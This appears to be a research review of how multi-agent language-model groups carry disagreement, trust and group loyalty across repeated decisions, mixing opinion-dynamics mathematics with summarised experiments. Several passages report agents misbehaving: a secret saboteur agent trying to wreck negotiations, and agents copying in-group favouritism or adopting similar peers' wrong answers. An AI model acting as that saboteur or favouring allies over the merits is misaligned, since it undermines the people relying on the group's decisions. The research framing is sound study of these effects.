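*Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models how the result of a vote affects voters' opinions, an effect the earlier calculations leave out.

1. The agents discuss an issue under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule until their opinions settle.
2. They vote, and the median of their final opinions becomes the result.
3. Each agent compares the result with its own opinion. If the distance is no more than a tolerance, τ, the agent will be partly stubborn in the next discussion. If the distance is greater, it will be fully stubborn and won't move at all.
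4. The next discussion starts from the final opinions of the last one.

All agents have the same tolerance, the influence weights never change, and every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents. Before the first discussion, the median of the starting opinions stands in for a vote. An agent can switch between compromising and refusing to compromise any number of times, depending on the results.

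Wang and colleagues prove that under these assumptions opinions always settle, whatever the tolerance, though not necessarily in agreement. They also prove that opinions reach consensus if the tolerance is at least half the distance between the highest and lowest starting opinions. If those are 80 and 20, a tolerance of at least 30 points is enough.

This guarantee cannot be improved without further assumptions. With four agents at 20 and four at 80, the median is 50 and every agent is 30 points away from it. If the tolerance is 29, no agent moves and the split is permanent, but if it is 30, all eight compromise and converge on 50.

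A moderate agent in an odd-sized group can have the same effect. Suppose three agents want 20, one wants 50 and three want 80, with a tolerance of 20 points. The median is 50, which is 30 points from each of the larger subgroups, so both harden and the moderate agent stays between them. As in the earlier example, the moderate agent gives a split group its compromise, but here the two sides stay apart because neither can tolerate it.

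The original group of seven behaves quite differently because its four speed agents are always at the median. They never become fully stubborn, however far they move, but the agents on the losing side do. With equal influence weights and a stubbornness of 0.2 for agents that compromise, the model gives these results.

| Tolerance | Discussions in which the cautious agents refuse to move | Number on which the group agrees |
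|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | None | 45.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 75.3 |
| 0 | All | 80 |

At a tolerance of 30, the cautious agents stay at 80 for the first discussion and draw the speed agents up to 57.9. The gap is then small enough for the cautious agents to accept the vote, and the group converges on 67.4. A minority with a lower tolerance for losing gets a result closer to its own position. The group also reaches consensus at a tolerance of 10, so the theorem's threshold of 30 is sufficient but not always necessary. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a three-agent example.

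In an example of the minority's advantage, one agent starts at 1 and four start at 0. The group agrees on 1/5 without feedback from the vote but on 5/7 with it, because the lone agent does not move until the others have come most of the way towards it. The 5/7 result requires a tolerance of at least 0.36. With a smaller tolerance, the lone agent would stay put for longer and pull the group even closer to 1.

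This assumption probably doesn't suit many language-model agents. In experiments by Han and colleagues, more agents abandoned their roles in lopsided groups, and Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less likely to give the right answer when fewer peers supported it. If losing agents became more agreeable, the result would be the opposite of the one in the table. However, a developer could make the assumption true by telling the cautious agents to hold firm whenever the group chooses a number too far below theirs.

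Proving convergence is harder when stubbornness depends on the vote. If stubbornness is fixed and the agents are well enough connected, every discussion averages their opinions in the same way, and repeated discussions reliably bring the highest and lowest opinions closer together, which makes the process contractive. Voting feedback removes that guarantee, because a change in one agent's opinion may shift the median, which may change who is stubborn and therefore how opinions are averaged in the next discussion. If the agents with the highest and lowest opinions both refuse to move, the range doesn't shrink.

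Wang and colleagues instead start from the fact that averaging never raises the highest opinion or lowers the lowest, so each must approach a limit. If the two limits are the same, the group has reached consensus. If they differ, the extremes must belong to agents that have permanently stopped moving, because an agent at either extreme that kept compromising would eventually move farther inward than the limit allows. The remaining agents settle between these extremes.

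A third theorem gives conditions under which agents that start compromising never stop. It requires equal influence weights, the same minimum tolerance as the consensus theorem and fairly similar levels of stubbornness. For example, if the least stubborn compromising agent has a stubbornness of 0.2, the most stubborn one can have at most 0.6. If the levels differed more, some agents could move so much further than others that the median ended up too far from an agent that had been compromising, and that agent would refuse again.

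### How influence changes between issues

Past decisions can also change how much weight agents give one another's opinions. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) describes the DeGroot–Friedkin model, which Jia and colleagues introduced. In this model, agents average their opinions on each issue until they agree. An agent's *social power* is the weight that its starting opinion had in that agreement. On the next issue, the agent gives its own opinion a weight equal to its social power on the last one. An agent that was influential on one issue therefore gives others' opinions less weight on the next, which can make it more influential.

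Suppose one of the seven budget agents acts as coordinator. Each colleague gives the coordinator 40% of the attention it gives to others and divides the rest evenly among the other five. The coordinator divides its attention to others evenly among all six colleagues. If all seven agents start with the same self-weight, the coordinator has 29% of the power on the first issue and 33% on the second, and its share levels off at 36%. If the coordinator is one of the cautious agents, the number the group agrees on rises from 51.4 to 54.3, even though each agent's starting opinion is the same on every issue.

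Power doesn't have to concentrate. One theorem establishes only that agents' final power ranking follows how central they are in the network, though Noorazar and colleagues summarise it as showing that agents generally end up with equal power. Power becomes equal if every agent receives the same total attention from others. Two equal subgroups that mirror each other meet this condition however little they listen to each other, so this mechanism alone wouldn't push them further apart.

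A smaller subgroup can have more influence than its share of the votes. If each of the seven agents gives 75% of its outside attention to its own subgroup and 25% to the other, the three cautious agents have three of the seven votes but half the power on the first issue. Their power rises to slightly over 51% in the long run, a tiny shift compared with the effect of the network itself.

In the DeGroot–Friedkin model, each issue ends in agreement, so the model can explain who shapes a series of decisions but not why a disagreement persists. A later version adds the stubbornness of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Noorazar and colleagues report that in this version no single agent can take all the power, and that when two agents both influence a third, the more stubborn one gains more power. Gaining power also raises an agent's self-weight, so a stubborn subgroup could become slower to change its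 opinions as the series goes on.

For this to happen, agents must know how influential they were. *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (2025) treats how agents learn this as a separate problem. The developer of a system of language-model agents could tell each agent how influential it was after every meeting. Without such a report, an agent might judge its influence poorly or not at all.

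### Do language-model agents follow these equations?

The equations use numbers, but language-model agents usually exchange text. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss the character of a fictional person named Noah for 20 rounds. The agents started with stances from strongly positive to strongly negative, and another model scored the sentiment of each message. The researchers then estimated the weights and susceptibilities that best reproduced the scores.

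The fit was very good for DeepSeek V3 and poor for Mistral Large. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, high enough that a single discussion would remove most of the gap between two subgroups that listened to each other. But the researchers measured the fit on the same rounds they used for estimation. A good fit is fairly easy to get that way with only 19 round-to-round transitions and five free parameters per agent, especially if opinions barely move in the later rounds.

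Sentiment is a reasonable measure of whether an agent likes Noah, but a poor measure of what share of a budget it favors. An agent could write cheerfully about spending 80% on testing and grudgingly about spending 20%. Asking each agent for a percentage alongside its message would give the models a more direct measure.

The choice of topic matters more. He and colleagues chose a fictional person to limit the effect of what models already believe. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, instead used contested topics and compared how well equations predicted opinions in discussions they had not used for fitting. Adding a term that pulls agents towards an opinion specific to the model and topic cut the accumulated error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. They saw similar trends across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and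 several kinds of network.

The extended equation makes an agent's next opinion a weighted average of the opinions it hears, its starting opinion and this built-in bias. Suppose those weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and two subgroups of four again start at 20 and 80, with w still at 0.75. If all eight agents run on a model with a bias towards 80, the subgroups finish the first decision at 60 and 70. When opinions carry over, all eight agents are close to 76 after three decisions. The split has almost disappeared, but the group has moved towards the model's bias instead of the midpoint between its members' original opinions.

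If the speed agents instead run on a model with a bias towards 20, the gap levels off at 12 points, with the subgroups at 44 and 56. A difference in bias thus keeps the subgroups apart, as regularly returning to old values does, even if every agent starts from its last opinion. The weights are invented, but the comparison shows why a developer who wants a lasting split should care whether the two subgroups run on models with different biases.

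Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, also found that the final opinion depends strongly on the topic and the models' biases. Their agents usually reached consensus, and disagreement declined exponentially, as DeGroot's model predicts. But the opinion they agreed on was largely insensitive to their initial opinions. The network's structure was closely related to how quickly the agents converged, but it did not correctly predict which opinion they converged on.

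In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) raises the more serious objection that some agents don't average at all. He ran 73,080 controlled exchanges with eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) and measured how far each agent moved towards another agent's stated confidence in a claim. An agent that moves from 40 to 50 after hearing 80 gives the other opinion a weight of 0.25. Some agents moved past the other opinion (a weight above 1), and some moved away from it (a negative weight). The response also depended on how the message was worded.

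Repulsion would reverse the earlier conclusion about carry-over, and even weak repulsion could make a series of discussions widen the split between subgroups instead of closing it. The formula for two equal subgroups still applies when each agent gives its own side a weight of 1.05 and the other side −0.05. With λ at 0.8, each decision then multiplies the gap by 1.67 until the agents reach the ends of the scale.

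When Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents using the responses he had measured, a standard measure of network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final outcome. The models' own drift and the wording of messages mattered far more. This conflicts less with Yazici and colleagues than the title of Dhayalkar's paper suggests, because their network result was about how fast opinions change, while his was about where they end up. The models he tested are also small by current standards, and he measured confidence in individual claims rather than choices between values.

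The influence weights are also hard to infer from message logs. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent can see and what shapes its beliefs. In the budget group, a cautious agent may receive messages from all six colleagues but be influenced only by the two that support its view. A developer who filled in W from the logs would then weight all six equally and predict that the gap would close much sooner than it does.

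These experiments test the equations within single discussions, not the link between one decision and the next. Testing that link would require asking the agents privately for their preferred percentage before anyone speaks in each meeting. If the eight agents had finished the previous meeting at 40 and 60, answers near those numbers would support the concatenated model, while answers near 20 and 80 would mean the instructions had restored the split. Running the same series with memory switched off would show how much of any difference came from what the agents remembered.

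## How memory, trust and group loyalty carry disagreement forward

The mathematical models pass an opinion from one decision to the next as a number. Language-model agents usually work from text, such as minutes, a summary of earlier meetings or notes about their colleagues. This text may remind an agent of its own last position. It may also change how the agent treats colleagues who opposed it, so a dispute about caution can affect an unrelated vote.

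Suppose the budget group needs five votes to approve a launch, and the three cautious agents block it. The minutes list who voted against it. Before the next meeting, one speed agent shortens the minutes to a note that agent 6 blocks launches. The speed agent now trusts agent 6 less. When agent 6 proposes hiring an in-house tester, the speed agent votes no, although it would have accepted the same proposal from any other agent.

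The launch dispute affected the hiring vote through a record, a summary of that record and a change in trust, and each of these steps can go wrong.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Recording the outcome | The minutes list votes but not reasons, so a principled objection looks like obstruction. |
| Summarising or retrieving the record | The note leaves out the reason, the issue or the name, or the system never retrieves it. |
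| Updating trust | The agent loses trust in an honest opponent or keeps trusting a saboteur. |
| Voting or making an offer | The agent ignores its trust, or lets it outweigh the merits of a good proposal. |

Some of these failures reduce disagreement. If the system never retrieves the note about agent 6, the speed agent judges the hiring proposal on its merits. But the system may also fail to retrieve a compromise that the two sides reached last week, in which case they will have to negotiate it again.

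In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a remembered position would change an agent's starting opinion, while a change in trust would change the influence weights.

### Short notes about past opponents

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, had 104 agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played the same opponents, about six on average, for five rounds. In every game, both agents chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and its opponent got nothing. Five agents had instructions to keep defecting. The others saw their opponent's number, the results of their last three rounds against it, and a private note of at most two sentences, which they rewrote after each round to cover all their games.

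When all the agents ran on GPT-5.5, they cooperated 95.4% of the time without the five defectors and 83.0% with them. With GLM-4.7, the rate fell from 77.9% to 65.4%.

Part of this drop is expected, because the five agents defect and their neighbours have good reason to defect against them. If the ordinary agents had always defected against those five and treated everyone else as before, the rate would have been about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for GLM-4.7. The actual rates were 3 to 5 points lower, which suggests that ordinary agents also became less cooperative with one another.

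The private notes could explain this. Several contained the general lesson that "cooperation feels unsafe", and an agent with that note may defect against a neighbour that has never betrayed it. In the budget group, a speed agent might write that compromise fails, without mentioning that it failed with one colleague on one issue.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Chen and colleagues averaged results over three runs and did not repeat the game without the notes. The agents also saw each opponent's recent record, which could have made them more careful in general. And the five defectors never changed their strategy, whereas agents with opposed values may be willing to compromise.

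One small, informal pilot compared agents with and without memory. Three Claude agents, acting as proposer, critic and synthesiser, discussed a rotating list of claims for about 50 rounds. Their word choices became more different over time in the run with memory and showed no clear trend in the run without it. But the average difference was almost the same in both runs, and with memory it peaked around the middle and then fell slightly. The pilot had only one run per condition, and the agents always spoke in the same order. Word choice is also a weak measure of disagreement, since a critic that reads its own old criticisms may repeat their phrasing.

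### Trust over twenty negotiations

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied trust on its own by making it the only thing that carried over from one negotiation to the next. Five agents represented organisations with different interests, such as a drone delivery company, a privacy coalition and a couriers' guild. They negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, or 1,024 possible deals. Every agent privately scored the options, up to a total of 100, and had a minimum score below which it preferred no deal.

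The five agents took turns proposing a complete deal, for up to 15 rounds. A deal passed if four of them accepted it, counting the proposer. The other four voted at the same time, without seeing each other's votes on that deal.

One agent, the saboteur, secretly tried to make every negotiation fail. Each project had between 7 and 10 deals that met the minimums of all four honest agents. They could therefore always reach a deal without the saboteur, but only if all four voted yes. In one version, two honest agents were hard bargainers, which hold out for more than their minimum, and two were more flexible. The other version had one hard bargainer and three flexible agents.

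After each negotiation, every agent read the public transcript and gave each of the others a trust score from 0 to 1. The transcript was then discarded, and only the scores remained. All scores started at 0.5, and the researchers compared three ways of updating them.

1. In the *beta reputation system*, the agent counts favourable and unfavourable observations and a formula does the rest. With running totals of p favourable and n unfavourable observations, trust is (p + 1)/(p + n + 2). Totals of 3 and 1 therefore give 0.67. Older observations gradually lose weight.
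2. In the rubric method, the agent calculates five measures of obstruction from the votes and the stated reasons, then chooses how to weight them.
3. In the free-form method, the agent chooses its own criteria.

The rubric and free-form methods both set the new score to 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest assessment. If an agent starts at 0.5 and keeps receiving assessments of 0.2, its score falls to 0.41 after one negotiation and to about 0.25 after five.

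The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The other models agreed so often, or accepted so many deals below their minimum, that trust could do little to improve their results. Gemini and Grok both identified the saboteur quickly. With two hard bargainers, 82.5% to 100% of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest trust by the fifth negotiation.

Although agents knew whom to distrust, no group that received only trust scores agreed significantly more often than a group without them. Some groups also received instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. In a further test with Grok, Sarker and colleagues gave agents with instructions the scores that agents without instructions had formed. The table shows how often Grok's groups with one hard bargainer reached agreement. Without trust scores, they did so 45.5% of the time.

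| Method | Scores only | The same scores, used with instructions | Instructions from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Agreement was therefore 16.5 to 30.5 points higher when agents had instructions for using the same information. The researchers call the unused value the *trust–agreement gap*. It is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing trust scores under any instruction, minus the rate it actually reaches. Because nobody can try every instruction, the measured difference is a lower bound on the gap.

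The instructions worked well only when the scores were informative. Grok's groups with one hard bargainer agreed 49.0% of the time when every score stayed at 0.5, and 55.5% of the time when scores were random. With two hard bargainers, reusing Grok's scores with instructions raised agreement by at most 8 points, too little to rule out chance. Adding instructions made no significant difference for Gemini, even though its trust scores were the most accurate.

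### Why distrust did not change the deciding votes

Most failed negotiations came close to success. Once the saboteur rejected a good deal, one more rejection from an honest agent was enough to block it. With two hard bargainers, a single honest agent's rejection blocked a good deal in around 90% of the failed negotiations among Gemini agents with trust scores, and in up to 48% of those among Grok agents. The hard bargainer that cast the deciding vote usually distrusted the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive.

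To use its trust score well, the hard bargainer had to reason that the saboteur would reject any deal and that its own yes vote was therefore needed. Some agents concluded instead that the saboteur's rejection would block the deal, so they saw no point in accepting it.

Grok's hard bargainers came closer to the right conclusion when they had instructions. When they settled, they cited the saboteur's continued blocking 62% of the time, compared with 35% when they had the same scores but no instructions. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or set aside their trust in 74% to 94% of their deciding rejections, which may explain why the instructions didn't help them.

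Trust affected how agents voted. When an offer met an agent's minimum, the agent was 9 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept it from a highly trusted proposer than from a distrusted one. This usually meant rejecting the saboteur's proposals, but when Gemini used the rubric, most of the distrusted proposers whose offers came to a vote were honest hard bargainers.

### How a voting minority can lose trust

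Gemini's mistake with the rubric matters for opposed subgroups because agents with unpopular values may also look obstructive. Under the rubric's definitions, this could happen in the budget group with the five-vote rule. If each of the seven agents proposes its preferred number once, 20 for the speed agents and 80 for the cautious ones, and votes only for proposals that match its values, no proposal passes.

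| Measure of obstruction | Speed agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of others' proposals that failed by one vote and that it rejected | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the other six agents that rejected its proposal | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Share of its votes that were rejections without which the proposal would have passed | 0 | 0.67 |
| Share of its own proposals that failed by one vote | 1 | 0 |
| Share of its votes that contradicted its stated priorities | 0 | 0 |
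| Average | 0.30 | 0.47 |

If all five measures have equal weight, each speed agent receives a trust assessment of 0.70 and each cautious agent receives 0.53. If the same votes recur every week, trust will settle at those levels. Cautious agents would also rate one another at 0.53, because the rubric uses only public behaviour.

No agent in this example has done anything wrong, and the speed agents have rejected proposals just as firmly as the cautious ones. The difference in blame comes from the size of the subgroups. A proposal fails if three agents reject it, so when the three cautious agents vote no, each of them looks responsible. When the four speed agents vote no, the proposal would still have failed if any one of them had voted yes, so they get no blame under the first and third measures.

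Sarker and colleagues count trust as low only when it is below 0.45, so a score of 0.53 is not low. But an agent can choose its own weights, and one that gave more weight to the first measure would trust the cautious agents much less.

Free-form assessment has a similar weakness. Agents that chose their own criteria put about three-quarters of the weight on consistency with stated priorities and willingness to compromise. An agent with strong values should score well on consistency and badly on compromise, so its colleagues' trust in it could depend on which of the two their model weights more heavily. Grok gave consistency about half of the total weight, while Gemini gave compromise more weight than Grok did.

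### Favouring one's own group

Distrust of one cautious agent matters more if colleagues extend it to everyone on that agent's side. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) studied group loyalty among agents whose groups had no shared values. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log recorded each agent's group and who gave what to whom.

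Each agent then made several separate decisions, with or without the log and with group labels visible or hidden. The measure of favouritism was the points an agent gave its own group's candidate minus the points it gave the other.

The result changed greatly depending on whether the agent could keep points for itself. In one version of the task, it had to give away all ten points. In the other, it could keep some or all of them, so being generous meant keeping fewer. The table shows how many points of favouritism came from the label alone and how many more came from the ten rounds of history.

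| Model | Label alone, free giving | Label alone, costly giving | Added by history, free giving | Added by history, costly giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, the label alone often led agents to give most of the points to their own group, so history could add little. When giving was costly, the label's effect typically fell to about 2 points in the models that had shown one, and history became the larger influence. History significantly increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. This effect grew with the number of rounds before levelling off. It also extended to strangers who carried a familiar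 label but had not taken part in the ten rounds.

Chen argues that the earlier one-off experiments on group labels overstated the effect of a bare label because the agents lost nothing by giving. The criticism is fair for predicting how agents divide money they could keep, but voting may sometimes be more like the earlier experiments. A speed agent that doesn't care who supplies the office furniture loses nothing by backing an ally's choice. If the vote concerns its own budget, backing an ally means giving something up, and the record of past cooperation should matter more.

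### What agents learn from the log

An agent that favours its group after ten rounds may have become attached to it or may be copying what it has seen. To separate these explanations, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. When the log showed each group favouring its own members, the agents usually did the same. When it showed everyone dividing points equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points. When it showed an agent's own group favouring the other one, all 15 OpenAI models also favoured the other group. This is strong evidence that the agents were following an observed norm, since attachment to their own group would not make them favour its rival.

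Some favouritism appeared with the invented logs but not in a live trial. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies after live rounds, where all the agents had started with equal splits and there was no favouritism to copy. After reading a log in which each group favoured itself, it showed 5.6 points of favouritism. A developer who tested the model only with agents that split points equally could wrongly conclude that it never takes sides. Claude Opus 5.5 showed only 0.83 points of favouritism after reading the same kind of log, although it readily copied generosity towards the other group.

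An individual's record could outweigh the group's. In another invented log, the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy towards it, while the candidate from the other group had been generous. With group labels hidden, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the stingy ally. With labels visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly favoured the ally instead. A cautious agent that has helped colleagues who prioritise speed might keep their support despite the split, but displaying team names beside every proposal could make this harder.

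These results depend partly on the prompt. Rewriting the task in plain prose eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1-mini, and only the nine stronger OpenAI models showed a substantial effect with all four wordings. The agents also gave points individually and never made a joint decision.

If voting works in a similar way, group loyalty could make a group whose values divide it in several ways behave as if it had a single split. In the crosscutting arrangement described at the start, two speed agents and two cautious agents all prefer low cost, so they should vote together on that issue. But if the minutes show two teams that always support their own members, the two pairs may begin to reject each other's cost proposals.

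### Shared values or shared labels

Arbitrary labels can produce loyalty once they have a history, but members of real subgroups also have something in common. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested whether agents give more weight to peers who resemble them. They gave an agent a persona and a multiple-choice question, then showed it the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. In the main test, both peers were wrong, and the researchers compared how often agents that had answered correctly on their own switched to each peer's answer.

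Similarity mattered more as the contrast between the peers increased. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's wrong answer more often than the other peer's, by 4.3 percentage points at the smallest contrast and 20.8 at the largest. For Qwen3-8B, the difference rose from 0 to 35.5 points. It almost disappeared when the researchers hid the peers' personas.

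The effect also made agents less likely to accept a correct answer from someone unlike them. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions.

| Which peer was right | Smallest contrast | Largest contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.5% | 52.8% |
| The different peer | 71.9% | 58.0% |
| The similar peer | 72.9% | 87.0% |

When the contrast was smallest, a correct answer helped about equally whichever peer gave it, but when the contrast was largest, it helped much more if it came from the similar peer. This would be a serious problem for two subgroups with very different values, because evidence could settle a factual dispute within one subgroup without persuading the other.

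Most of the influence, however, did not depend on similarity. With only one peer, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time if that peer was similar and 30.8% if it was different.

The study cannot show whether shared values cause the preference, because its personas combined values with jobs, interests and backgrounds. In one example, the persona was a software engineer who values evidence-based decisions, the similar peer was a data scientist, and the different peer was an artist who values creativity. The engineer might prefer the data scientist because of shared values, a related profession or an impression of greater expertise. The personas varied widely, so differences in expertise should partly cancel out, but the effects of shared values and related professions are hard to separate. The models are also several generations old, and each trial was a single exchange with no history.

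Together with the results on arbitrary groups, this suggests that agents can favour one another without sharing values, and that visible similarity can add to the effect. A direct test would compare the influence of shared values with that of team labels. A cautious agent on the Blue team could choose between two equally good office suppliers, one proposed by a cautious agent on the Gold team and the other by a Blue agent that values speed, in a decision where neither speed nor caution matters. If the agent usually sided with the Gold agent, shared values would be the stronger influence. Repeating the test after ten meetings with recorded votes would show whether experience changes the result.

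Lei and colleagues also tried three ways of reducing the bias. The simplest worked best, which was to instruct agents to judge each answer on its correctness and ignore any similarity to the peer who gave it. But questions about values may have no correct answer. Hiding who made a proposal until after the vote could work better, since the bias depended on the agents seeing the personas.

### What clearing memory would gain and lose

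If records carry disagreement forward, a developer could wipe them after every decision. The speed agent would then forget that agent 6 blocked a launch and consider the hiring proposal afresh. A mistaken trust score could not build up over several weeks. In Chen's costly task, removing the log would also remove most of the favouritism from the models that had learned it.

But the history of cooperation also made agents more generous overall, an effect most groups would want to keep. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without the history, while all but two of the OpenAI models kept between 0 and 2.8 with it. Wiping the log would remove this added generosity along with the added partiality to their own side.

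Wiping the trust scores would also remove the group's warning about saboteurs. In the negotiation experiment, trust scores with instructions raised agreement by up to 23 points compared with no scores. Agents that received scores without instructions would have lost little from a wipe, because they used the scores poorly.

As the earlier calculations showed, wiping memory would also erase the two sides' concessions while leaving the split in place.

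A narrower approach is to hide the parts of the record that encourage loyalty. Removing group labels isn't enough. In Chen's experiment, agents remembered who belonged to which group, so favouritism continued. It fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models only when the candidates also had new names. Renaming agents every week would prevent grudges and alliances, but it would also protect saboteurs and prevent helpful opponents from earning a good reputation.

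Adding to the record can sometimes repair more damage than time alone. Chen had two members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6-terra's favouritism depended on what had happened next.

| Response to the mistreatment | Points of favouritism towards own group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The two members apologised | 6.1 |
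| They returned the points | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group publicly reprimanded them | 9.3 |

The reprimand probably worked best because it changed what the agent could see its group doing. But it rebuilt loyalty within a group, and the experiment did not test whether a similar statement would improve relations between two opposed groups. Stronger loyalty within each subgroup might even make the split worse.

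The budget group could write down the conflict itself instead of wiping the record. A note that agent 6 blocks launches mixes a fact about one vote with a judgement of one agent. A better entry would record that all seven agents gave the launch 9 for speed and 3 for caution, that four prioritised speed and three caution, and that the launch got four of the five votes it needed. It would also list anything that could reopen the question, such as a trial result that raises the caution score to 6. At the next meeting, the agents could reuse the agreed scores and discuss only their different priorities.

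Such an entry should avoid permanent team names. In Chen's experiment, the logs listed each agent's group beside every gift, and agents learned to favour the groups shown in the logs. Recording positions issue by issue would also show when an agent that values speed and one that values caution voted together, which a list of each team's wins and losses would omit. To test this, a developer could run the same series of decisions with full minutes, short notes, explicit conflict entries or no memory, and compare how often agents reject proposals that suit their own values but come from an opponent.

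## When a split becomes hard to reverse, and what signals it

Trust and agreement can reinforce each other. If a speed agent gives more weight to colleagues who agree with it, its views move closer to theirs, so it agrees with them more often and trusts them more. Its disagreements with the cautious agents lower its trust in them, so their arguments influence it less at the next meeting. The split can then continue even after its original cause is gone.

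### How disagreement turns into distrust

Suppose a cautious agent is 90% sure that a launch would fail a safety check. It also thinks a certain speed agent is 80% likely to be reliable, meaning its claims are true, and 20% likely to be misleading, meaning its claims are false. The speed agent then claims that the launch would pass. Either the launch would pass and the speed agent is reliable (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), or the launch would fail and the speed agent is misleading (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). By Bayes' rule, the cautious agent's trust in the speed agent falls from 80% to 31% (0.08/0.26), while its confidence that the launch would fail falls only from 90% to 69% (0.18/0.26).

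A second such disagreement, on a different question, lowers the cautious agent's trust in its colleague to 5%. From then on, the agent treats the colleague's claims as evidence for the opposite. If it has no opinion on a third question, hearing the colleague say yes makes it 95% sure that the answer is no. If the colleague had agreed with it on the first question, trust would have risen from 80% to 97%.

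Each step makes sense if every colleague is either reliable or misleading. But an honest colleague with different values is neither, and an agent that reasons this way will class that colleague as misleading if the two disagree often enough.

In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a simulated population a more elaborate version of this rule. Each agent had yes-or-no opinions on five issues and a level of distrust for every other agent. In each interaction, one agent heard another's opinion on one issue and updated its opinions and its distrust. When the message was surprising, the agent made the larger change to whichever of the two it was less certain about.

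In eight runs with 400 agents each, agents that started with random opinions and random levels of trust separated into two camps. Members of the same camp agreed with and trusted one another, and they opposed and distrusted the other camp. The agents had no group bias, so small differences at the start determined who joined which camp.

The researchers then gave each agent one of two arbitrary labels. A biased agent reacted to a message as if it agreed more with senders that shared its label and less with those that did not. The outcome depended on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it.

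| Bias | Result |
|---|---|
| Very weak, or held by very few agents | Two camps, unrelated to the labels |
| Moderate and widespread, favouring the agent's own label | Both trust and opinions follow the labels |
| Strong but held by only some agents, favouring their own label | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |
| Widespread, favouring the other label | Distrust among agents with the same label, and no consistent camps |

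When trust followed the labels but opinions did not, a population could stay that way for a very long time. When the researchers extended 12 such runs from 500 interactions per pair to a million, the average link between opinions and labels rose only from 0.033 to 0.034. In another set of simulations, agents reached consensus when enough of them were made more tolerant of all messages, regardless of sender.

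These agents are simple learners, so Caticha and colleagues tested whether a language model updates in a similar way. They had gpt-5.6-luna answer questions from fictional records and told it how often another analyst had been right. They then measured how much contrary evidence it took to reverse the model's answer, with and without the analyst's opinion. The opinion moved the model in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In a separate test, the model rated how sound another agent's judgement was before and after that agent agreed or disagreed with it. This measure of trust changed as predicted in 86.0% of 712 measurements.

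The tests support the individual steps of the loop in one model, but they don't show that a group of language-model agents would go through enough of those steps to form two camps.

### When the evidence changes but the group does not

A group has *hysteresis* if its state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. Undoing the cause of a change may then fail to undo the change. Kong, Leonard and Hein (2026), in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making*, demonstrate this with agents that try to track a changing situation. Each agent combines its own observation, o, with messages from k neighbours. Its estimate is

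e = (o + ω × sum of messages) / (1 + kω)

where ω is the weight of one message relative to the agent's own observation.

Suppose the seven budget agents have all been voting to launch. The evidence can range from +1, which favours launching, to −1, which favours testing. Each agent hears only how the other six voted, with a launch vote counting as +1 and a test vote as −1. If ω is 0.5, an agent gives its own observation twice the weight of any one colleague's vote. When the evidence changes to −1, each agent's estimate is (−1 + 3)/(1 + 3), or 0.5. That still favours launching, so all seven will keep voting to launch for as long as the evidence stays at −1.

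If the agents share their estimates instead of their votes, each agent's estimate falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.125, then −0.156, so the group switches to testing in the third round.

In the group that shares only votes, the evidence would have to fall below −3 to end the launches. Once the agents had switched to testing, it would have to rise above +3 for them to launch again. Between −3 and +3, the group repeats its last choice. Letting agents abstain, with an abstention counting as 0, narrows this range. If agents abstain whenever their estimate is closer to 0 than to either vote, their estimates turn against launching once the evidence falls below −1.

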